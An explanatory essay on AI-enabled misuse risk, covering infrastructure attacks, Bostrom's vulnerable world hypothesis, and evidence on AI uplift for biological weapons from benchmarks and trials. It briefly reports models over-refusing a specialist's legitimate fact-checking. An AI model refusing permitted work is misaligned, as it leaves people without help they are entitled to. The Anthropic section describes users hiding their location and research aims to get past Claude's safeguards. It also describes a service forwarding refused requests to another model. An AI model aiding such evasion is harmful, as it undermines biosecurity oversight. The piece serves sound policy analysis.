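The Russian military aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, according to the US and British governments, but it spread to companies around the world. A White House assessment reported by *Wired* put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said this took ten days, and that shipping volume fell by only 20% in the meantime because staff did the work by hand.

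Luck as well as resourcefulness helped Maersk recover. *Wired* found that the malware had wiped nearly every copy of a database that controlled access to the company's network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. A backup that stays connected to the network may be lost in the same attack.

In July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed their computers. *Misuse Risks* recounts that airlines stopped flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and banks stopped processing transactions. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, and a fix was available almost at once, but many machines could not start up to receive it. Technicians had to repair those machines individually, and delivering the fix took up most of the recovery time.

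All three systems recovered within days or weeks, which is good evidence that infrastructure can usually be repaired after an accident or a single attack. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who returns during the repairs, since two of the events were accidents and NotPetya's attackers did not keep attacking Maersk as it rebuilt. An attacker also has strong reason to look for faults that engineers did not expect, and Manheim observes that making systems tolerant of expected faults can leave them fragile to others.

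### More people able to act

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) calculates how the danger grows with the number of actors. If E people or groups are each able to cause a catastrophe, and each has the same probability P of doing so in a given year, the chance that none of them has done it after y years is (1 − P)^(E × y).

If each capable actor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attack that year is about 1% with 1,000 actors and about 63% with 100,000. The risk rises even if the additional actors are no more malicious than the first 1,000.

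This premise holds only if the number of capable actors grows and some of the newcomers would act. In this model, actors count as capable only if they can complete every step, including delivery, so better defences reduce their number. As a rough proxy for biology, Sotos uses the about 180,000 people who wrote five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people are able to create new pathogens.

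If P is 1 in 100,000, even the smaller number gives a 26% chance of an attack each year and only a 5% chance of no attack over ten years. No known deliberate release has caused a pandemic, so either P is much lower or far fewer people can complete every step. In either case, a model that makes more people capable still raises the risk, but from a lower starting point.

The calculation also assumes that the actors decide independently, which is doubtful. People join cults and armies, imitate one another and respond to the same wars. Suppose that the 100,000 actors form 10,000 groups of ten, whose members always act together. The chance of any attack in a year falls from 63% to about 10%, but each attack involves ten actors, so the average number of attackers stays the same.

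Uncertainty about P has a similar effect. If P is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 100,000, its average is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one of the 100,000 actors attacks falls from 63% to 43%. Differences between individuals have the opposite effect. Sotos points out that one capable person who is certain to act makes the catastrophe certain, however peaceful everyone else is.

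P may also be different for the newcomers than for the experts. Someone who has spent ten years training in biology has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. A person who relies on an AI model may have neither, which could make P higher for newcomers. It could also be lower if most of them have no interest in the subject.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

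Bostrom illustrates what a black ball might be like by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If students could make such bombs at home, some small fraction would, and many cities would be destroyed. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which has kept them in the hands of a few states, but nobody knew beforehand that they would be hard to make.

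Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crime, the world has a limited ability to solve global problems together, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

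Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% would be more than a billion people. A model could therefore easily cross a developer's threshold for catastrophic harm in a world that is not vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it must be to make if civilisation is to survive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years under present conditions. Bostrom's paper also covers technologies that give states a reason to strike first, harms that accumulate from many small actions, and accidents, but the argument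 about AI misuse is closest to the case where destruction becomes too easy.

Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but he does not claim to have shown that it is true. A period of vulnerability can end, for example when protection becomes affordable. Vaccines, patches and backups could provide such protection, and the dispute is largely about whether they would arrive in time.

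Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. Nielsen takes both possibilities seriously and sees a range of positions between them. He also argues that the laws of physics and the state of technology do not by themselves determine how vulnerable the world is. For example, whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immunity people already have. A society can therefore make itself less vulnerable without controlling every possible attacker.

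Nielsen finds less reassurance in the idea that anything so dangerous would already have happened. Very few of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, and someone who understands a subject can search for others deliberately.

Ćirković objects to the urn analogy in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. The paper argues that inventions build on earlier ones, so researchers could map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. It also argues that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation isn't fixed, and suggests that totalitarianism radicalises many of them and that limiting it would reduce their number. If so, the actors in the calculation above are not independent, since one regime or ideology could raise P for thousands of people at once. The mapping proposal is harder to accept, because a good map would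 also help people looking for dangerous technologies.

Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that such thinking would lead powerful states to define what threatens "humanity" and use emergency measures to protect their own interests. They object to the remedy, but the hypothesis could be true even if the remedy were intolerable. Their objection does raise the standard of evidence for acting on the hypothesis, because responding to a false alarm would take away a good deal of people's freedom.

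Manheim thinks Bostrom has overlooked another danger. Civilisation might collapse without ever drawing a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, because many useful technologies together make it too fragile to survive a shock. His argument rests on three assumptions: that at least one vital system keeps trading resilience for efficiency, that society never becomes rich enough to afford ample spare capacity, and that some weaknesses remain hard to find. AI could undermine the last assumption by making weaknesses easier to find, but this would reduce the danger only if the systems' owners fixed them before attackers exploited them.

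### Where biology and infrastructure differ

The argument is stronger for biology. If each infected person infects more than one other on average (an R above 1), a pathogen can keep spreading without further action by the attacker, and the outbreak grows with each generation of infections before defenders respond. Defenders may have to develop a remedy, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, and none of this can reverse the deaths that have already occurred. This conclusion applies only to pathogens that spread well between people. An attack with a less transmissible pathogen could still kill many people, but the harm would be limited, as it is in a blackout.

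Infrastructure damage spreads through connections that people built and can cut. The 2003 cascade stopped at the edge of the affected network, and Maersk kept most of its business going by hand. An attack would be impossible to contain only if it prevented repairs or struck so many places that there were not enough engineers and spare parts to fix them.

The number of attackers therefore matters differently for pandemics and for infrastructure. One successful release might be enough for a pandemic, so the chance of at least one attack matters most. One attack on infrastructure is more likely to resemble the events of 2003 or 2017, so the chance of several attacks matters more. If 100,000 independent actors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of five or more attacks in that year is only about 0.4%. But the assumption of independence is least safe for infrastructure,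 because a single flaw in widely used software could expose thousands of organisations on the same day, and one attacker with enough AI agents could try to exploit it in all of them.

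## How could AI help biological weapons spread?

The yearly chance of a biological catastrophe depends partly on how many people could cause one, and the death toll depends on what those people could make. AI could raise the chance by giving more people access to existing biological threats, or raise the death toll by helping experts create worse ones. These are separate claims about different people, although public debate often treats them as a single danger.

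### More people, or worse weapons

The claim that AI could help more people make biological weapons mainly concerns chatbots. Textbooks and journals already contain a great deal of biology, but a beginner may struggle to find the right parts and understand them. A chatbot can draw on many sources, explain them in simple terms, and raise points the beginner didn't know to ask about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI systems help novices find and understand relevant information faster than they could with internet searches alone.

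The claim about worse weapons mainly concerns biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data about genes, proteins and other molecules. Scientists use them to predict how biological parts work and to design new ones, often for medicines. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a virus not seen in nature. The virus infects bacteria, not people. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes an older example, in which researchers reversed the purpose of a drug-discovery system and it generated designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The researchers did not make the molecules.

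Automated laboratories, in which machines carry out experiments from digital instructions, matter to both claims. They might do some of the manual work that beginners lack the skill for, and let experts test many more designs. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* suggests that AI may not transform the risk but could weaken existing barriers, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

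| System | Who would gain most | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | People with little training | More people reach known dangers |
| Biological design tools | Experts who can judge and build a design | Experts reach worse dangers |
| Automated laboratories | Either group, depending on who can use them | Both |

Agents blur these distinctions because they could operate a design tool for somebody who did not know how to use one. Some experts quoted by Bettelheim and Owens would prefer AI systems that are built for a specific research purpose and cannot plan and act by themselves. But other researchers worry about specialised tools too. A group from Fordham, Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities warned in 2026 that developers were often releasing new biological models without basic safety assessments.

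The distinction also affects which safeguards are useful. A chatbot's refusal may stop a beginner, but it won't stop an expert who has already downloaded a design tool. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, also reported by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that less skilled people and states would find it easier to start. The survey measures experts' concern and cannot show whether a beginner with a chatbot would succeed.

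### What stopped earlier programmes

Scholars usually say biological weapons have been rare because few people have wanted them, and those who did had trouble with organisation, materials or practical skill. They disagree about how much each of these reasons mattered.

Materials receive a lot of attention because governments learned to think about proliferation from nuclear weapons, where scarce material is the main obstacle. Biology has no equivalent point of control, since most of the equipment has ordinary medical and industrial uses. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argues in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that officials wrongly concluded from this that weapons must be easy to make if the equipment is easy to buy.

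She and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet programmes, and she concluded that the main barrier was knowledge. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough to use them as weapons, even with help from leading universities. At one new Soviet institute, top civilian specialists spent about five years learning weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists were there to train them.

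Several of these veterans first told her that a terrorist group could easily make such a weapon. When she asked a Russian scientist to go through the whole process, he kept thinking of more things the group would need to know, and concluded that it was not so simple after all. Expert opinion on this question can mislead, because specialists may forget how much they had to learn. The exchange is weaker evidence about what a group could do with modern tools, since everyone she interviewed had worked in programmes that ended decades ago.

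The Soviet Union also had trouble moving a weapon between sites. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a weapon that scientists designed at a Russian institute and sent to a factory in Kazakhstan with samples and extensive written instructions. The factory took five years to produce it. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years, and the result still differed from the original.

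The factory did succeed after a long delay, so the Soviet case suggests that a patient state can overcome the skill barrier if it has experts to send. The factory also had to meet a high standard, because an army wants weapons it can store and rely on, while a terrorist group might settle for much less.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had no such experts. It had money, members with scientific degrees and several years in which the police largely left it alone. Its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anybody, and it used a chemical weapon in the subway attack. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former senior members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and found that the cult's rigid hierarchy had helped it start weapons programmes but distorted their development. Leaders could order the work to begin, but few people were in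 a position to tell them it was going badly.

Secrecy causes similar problems for state programmes. People learn practical skills by working together and discussing failures, but a covert programme tends to separate its staff and limit what they know. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that even the prospect of an inspection or a police visit can disrupt the work. Programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union, as well as Aum Shinrikyo, responded to such threats by suspending activities, moving equipment or destroying material.

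A chatbot might help with knowledge and planning, but it would help less with organizational problems, such as a cult leader who punishes bad news. It also gives few people a reason to want a biological weapon. Lack of intent may be the most important barrier, since many trained biologists have never tried to make one.

AI can greatly increase the risk from biological weapons even if, as critics of the alarm often say, it helps with only one part of a long process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has to overcome four independent obstacles and has a 1 in 10 chance with each. It succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If AI raises its chance with one obstacle to 1 in 2, the group succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. Almost every attempt still fails, but the risk is five times as high. The other obstacles keep the absolute risk small, but they don't reduce AI's proportional effect. AI's help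 would be irrelevant only if one of the other obstacles were practically impossible to overcome.

### Can written instructions replace practical skill?

The sharpest disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that cells are healthy without being able to explain how.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that instructions contain only what their writers could put into words. They also reflect the laboratory where the writers worked, so someone elsewhere has to adapt them to different equipment, conditions and staff. On this view, a chatbot's answer has the same limits as other instructions. Beginners can follow it but lack the experience to notice when it is wrong, and she points to experiments in which AI-generated guidance contained critical errors. An expert could make better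 use of it but would still have to check it in the laboratory.

She also rejects the idea that tacit knowledge is just tips that nobody has bothered to write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it. Some exists only within a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. No one person can have all of it, so she doubts that a lone attacker with an AI model could replace a programme.

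Kathleen Vogel reached a similar conclusion from modern research in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She criticised security assessments that concentrate on new technology and ignore how scientists get it to work. One of her cases was a team that built a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002. She found that the team had relied on craft skills that even trained scientists had difficulty reproducing, although many commentators had taken the experiment as proof that published science had made such work easy.

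SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, disputes the conclusion of critics like these. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They complain that people use “tacit knowledge” for both routine manual skills, which a beginner can learn within weeks, and the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic skills, so the years it takes to become an expert offer little protection.

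There is evidence that basic laboratory skills are common. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, an international contest in engineering biological systems, and teenagers have edited bacteria at home. These examples show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence that such people could make a weapon, because students usually have supervisors, good equipment and a harmless organism to work with.

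Jia and colleagues therefore rely mostly on their claim about the simplest path. They could not safely publish full evidence for it, because that would mean describing the path, so outsiders have to take much of the claim on trust. The whole field has this problem, because the people best placed to settle the argument have good reason to withhold their evidence.

Their argument also implies that if basic skills are enough, and people can learn them in weeks without a chatbot, then a great many people are already capable and AI adds little at this stage. The world would be more dangerous than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks, even without AI. AI could still matter a lot if it helped beginners with the harder judgements, or if many of them give up early because they have no one to ask. Jia and colleagues leave AI's effect to a later article.

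In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the related argument that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn dangerous practical work. But he was working with chemicals, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main point about biology is that living organisms are unpredictable and that experience with one may be of little use with another.

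The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is writing about a complete weapon, which a programme must produce, test and deliver. She argues that most assessments stop at production and mistake a biological agent for a weapon. SecureBio asks whether someone could cause serious harm at all. Both could be right if a person with modest skills could cause serious harm but could not come close to what the Soviet Union built.

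They disagree more directly about what the Soviet designers brought to Kazakhstan. A good chatbot might have saved the factory some of its five years if the designers mainly answered questions that the instructions had left open, but it would have helped much less if they mainly passed on habits that neither they nor their hosts could describe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the first possibility to some extent, finding that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and that newer ones can give tailored advice through live video and audio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) goes further, suggesting that models may be materially lowering the expertise barrier, though it tested people on computer-based tasks.

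Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about errors will probably weaken as models make fewer errors. Her point about teams and organisations should last longer, because someone working alone still lacks colleagues, however good a model's answers are. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position and think information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. This seems more plausible than either extreme, but "partly" could mean anything from a small convenience to a serious change. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that what counts is what a person can do at the bench under realistic conditions, and doubts that computer-based results can show this. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants similar evidence, and proposes that bodies such as the National Academies of Sciences study how working scientists use AI and where it fails them.

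### What Anthropic found in its own users' work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

| Research | What Claude did | How far safeguards limited it |
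|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus, with work planned at a military institute | Later helped to edit research documents | A safety filter blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how a family of poxviruses evades immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | The filter did not block it |
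| Cataloguing and redesigning venom toxins, with painkillers as a stated aim | Helped to build the catalogue and the design system | Work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports | Work went ahead largely unimpeded |

The scientists were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they got access to Claude by hiding their location. In some cases they also tried to hide what the research was about. One asked Claude to keep the identity of the materials vague in progress reports. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator of the service behind the mosquito-borne virus case was back within days.

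Anthropic says it is not claiming that these people intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are using its models for research with both peaceful and military uses, not as evidence that Claude is about to help someone carry out an attack. In the bird flu case, it judged the help to be mainly clerical and the uplift limited.

The company also chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such work is. A separate search gives better evidence. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many were worrying.

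All five cases involve working scientists, so they offer little support for the claim that chatbots bring weapons within reach of beginners. They are more relevant to the claim about experts, but these experts used a general-purpose model and not only specialised design tools. The usual division between chatbots for novices and design tools for experts therefore seems too simple, since a model that can draft a research proposal in an hour is useful to experts too.

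Anthropic designed its filter mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, which partly explains why the filter let so much of the toxin research through. The company concluded that a filter alone cannot both permit valuable research and stop harmful research, because the requests may be identical. It now thinks it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes that check users' identities and institutions.

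Outside experts disagreed sharply about what the cases meant. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also read the report early, said it gave real-world support to the fear that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens.

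Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing this type of work.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more cautious in Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*. He pointed out that the pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes also do legitimate medical research, and the United States funds such work to protect its troops. To identify a weapons programme, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and any other evidence that the country had one.

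The attempts at concealment are harder to interpret. Koblentz accepted that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but a scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude for any purpose. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the users could be legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues already receive. The request for vague progress reports is more troubling because a regional block does not explain it, though a scientist might want to protect unpublished results or follow an employer's rules.

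Some of this uncertainty disappeared as the story spread. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), which reprints an article by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, introduces the cases as proof that people are already trying to use AI to do harm, which Anthropic did not establish.

### Are present controls enough?

Quite a few scientists think existing measures are adequate, according to MIT Technology Review. One reason to think so is that making a pathogen still requires physical work. Jetelina, who discussed the question with epidemiologist Claire Dillavou, accepts that AI speeds up tasks that once took years of training. But all five of Anthropic's cases involved faster knowledge work, and she expects laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

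She also argues that nature limits what an attacker could achieve, because viruses tend to be either highly lethal or highly contagious. This is somewhat reassuring, but there are exceptions, such as smallpox, which killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still spread around the world.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defends existing policy more fully. She argues that export controls make a covert programme gather what it needs from different suppliers, and the parts may not work well together. The programme then has to do more research, which exposes the gaps in its knowledge. These controls act on expertise and organisation, so they should work whether or not someone has a good chatbot. She opposes regulating AI as a first response because, she says, earlier scares about biotechnology produced expensive programmes that did little good.

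She thinks governments already have the right kinds of control but have not made them strong enough. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, has no system of inspections, and she considers it urgent to add one. She also wants richer countries to help others develop export controls.

Other experts think AI itself needs new controls. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced" or somebody shows that they work. Waiting for conclusive proof is dangerous because the proof might be an outbreak. Acting early also has a drawback, because the tools governments might restrict are helping scientists design vaccines and treatments.

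Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with finding and publishing the five cases, but objected that both steps were voluntary. He wrote that no US policy requires developers to test their models for biological risks at the level of national security. Greg Casar, a member of Congress who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, likewise complained to Common Dreams that the country is relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

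Weber would limit the most capable biological models to trusted researchers, which is close to what Anthropic now favours. This would let scientists with a good reason do work that a filter might block. But deciding whom to trust can be hard, as the Soviet programme shows. According to Anthropic, the programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Checking their credentials would only have confirmed that they were real scientists at real institutes.

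Restrictions by one company may also just move the work elsewhere. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the service that gave researchers access to Claude began sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered. Inglesby wants the government to review the most powerful models developed in the United States. That would hold American companies to a common standard, but it would not cover a model that a foreign developer had already released for anyone to download.

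## What have experiments found about AI help in biology?

Researchers have tested AI help in biology with exam questions, planning exercises on paper, and beginners working in real laboratories. The laboratory trials most closely resemble the real danger, but they are slow and expensive, and few have been done. AI models do very well on the exam questions but have so far made much less difference in the laboratory trials.

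### Question benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which researchers can score any model. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical problems with laboratory methods and failed experiments but leave out openly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a respondent earns credit only by picking every true statement and no false one. Human experts averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any help except AI or colleagues. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, did better than 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties.

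Experts who scored 22% could still have judged most of the statements correctly, because a question counts as right only if every statement in it is judged correctly. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert's chance of getting all six right is 0.78^6, or about 23%. For a model that is right 89% of the time, the chance is 0.89^6, or about 50%. A lead of 11 percentage points on each statement therefore produces a score more than twice as high.

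Models that anyone can download now beat the experts too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's Beam, on four tests from SecureBio.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
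| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

On the pathogen test, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%. Developers used to cite such tests as evidence that a model knew less than a specialist and was therefore unlikely to help much. They can no longer do so, and METR concludes that benchmarks alone are now not enough to assess the risk.

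Another SecureBio test measures whether a model will answer at all, using 398 high-risk requests that it should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, two other models refused 77.1% and 61.3%, and the remaining ten refused 35.9% or less. All 13 answered at least 97% of the harmless requests, which is encouraging for ordinary users, but specialists can be refused more often. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes trying to use AI agents to fact-check a review of this research and giving up because nearly every model refused.

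### From questions to laboratory decisions

Newer benchmarks test agents on longer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets three computer-based tasks that need both biology and programming, and every agent tested beat the median expert on all three. One task was to write instructions for a laboratory robot. In three follow-up experiments, a real robot ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled the intended DNA. Good results on a computer can therefore carry over to the laboratory, at least when a machine does the physical work.

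Agents do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the private records of laboratories. In each task, the agent receives everything the scientists knew at some point in a project and has to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while three other models scored between 18% and 30%. The agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use. However, the criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent might lose marks for a different choice that would also have worked.

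Real data are also messier than exam questions, with failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw results because earlier benchmarks relied on images and charts that scientists had selected for publication.

### Beginners answering questions with a model

All of these scores measure the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Scale AI and SecureBio, measured how well people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments answered the same kinds of question with and without models. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several models from the first half of 2025, including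 o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The study's best-known result, that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On the molecular biology test, the experts scored higher than the beginners with AI, at 32.5% against 25.3%.

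The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. The beginners were also overconfident. When they were completely certain of an answer, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can waste a week before anyone notices.

Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, they averaged 53.4% and the control group averaged 58.2%, but the difference was not significant. Everyone doing that set had received the key scientific paper at the start. The researchers' explanation is that AI would otherwise have contributed largely by finding the right source. This seems plausible, but they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

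Nearly 90% of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The researchers took this as evidence that the safeguards hardly hindered participants. The evidence is slightly weaker than that, because people don't always mention refusals.

### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, participants write a plan for an attack and experts judge whether it would work. This tests more of the steps involved in causing harm than a set of questions does, although nobody carries out the plan. In one early study, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p =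 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 in January 2024 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts with only the internet. The gain for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both of these studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are about three years old. But OpenAI's trial did give a hint that experts might gain more than students. Many later studies could not examine this possibility because they recruited only beginners.

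Unlike RAND's, Anthropic's internal trials in 2025 found that beginners planned noticeably better with AI, in this case Claude Opus 4, which helped persuade the company to apply stricter safeguards to that model. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, earlier trials of this sort had only about eight to ten participants. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that PhD-level biologists planned significantly better with its models than with the internet alone, though graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

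Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger exercise at Amazon. They recruited 527 people with a little scientific education and assigned each to one of four areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In biology, 45 people planned without AI and then revised their plans with it, another 45 worked without it throughout, and 49 had it from the start. The model was unreleased and lacked the safeguards that Amazon later added. Each plan's score was based on four to six ratings by experts who did not know which participants had used AI.

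Amazon set its standard for material uplift beforehand. An improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who used AI from the start and for those who used it to revise. The biology results did not meet this standard, although experts judged that 19% of the model-assisted biology work contained expert-level instruction. The results for radiological weapons did meet it, which makes the biology result more informative because it shows that the method can detect uplift when the uplift is large enough. The standard is still demanding, since a model that helped people only to start a plan, or only to improve one, would not have met it. Amazon added safeguards after the radiological result, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

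Reflection's exercise, published in November 2026, compared Beam with Kimi K3, a more capable open-weight model. Twenty people without scientific training, ten using each model, had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Experts graded the plans with a points scheme. The designers had left several important elements out of the scheme so that it would not be useful to an attacker.

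Beam users scored 0.4 on average and Kimi K3 users scored 6.6. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average drops to about 1.1. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, but concluded that neither model offered material uplift to beginners.

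The experiment cannot establish that conclusion because it had no group without AI. At most, it can provide evidence about the risk Beam adds beyond Kimi K3. The low scores suggest that most beginners would make no progress in five hours with either model. But the person who scored 56 may matter more for estimating danger than the 17 who scored zero, because one capable attacker would be enough to cause harm. An average over ten people is very weak evidence of how common such people are.

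### Two trials in real laboratories

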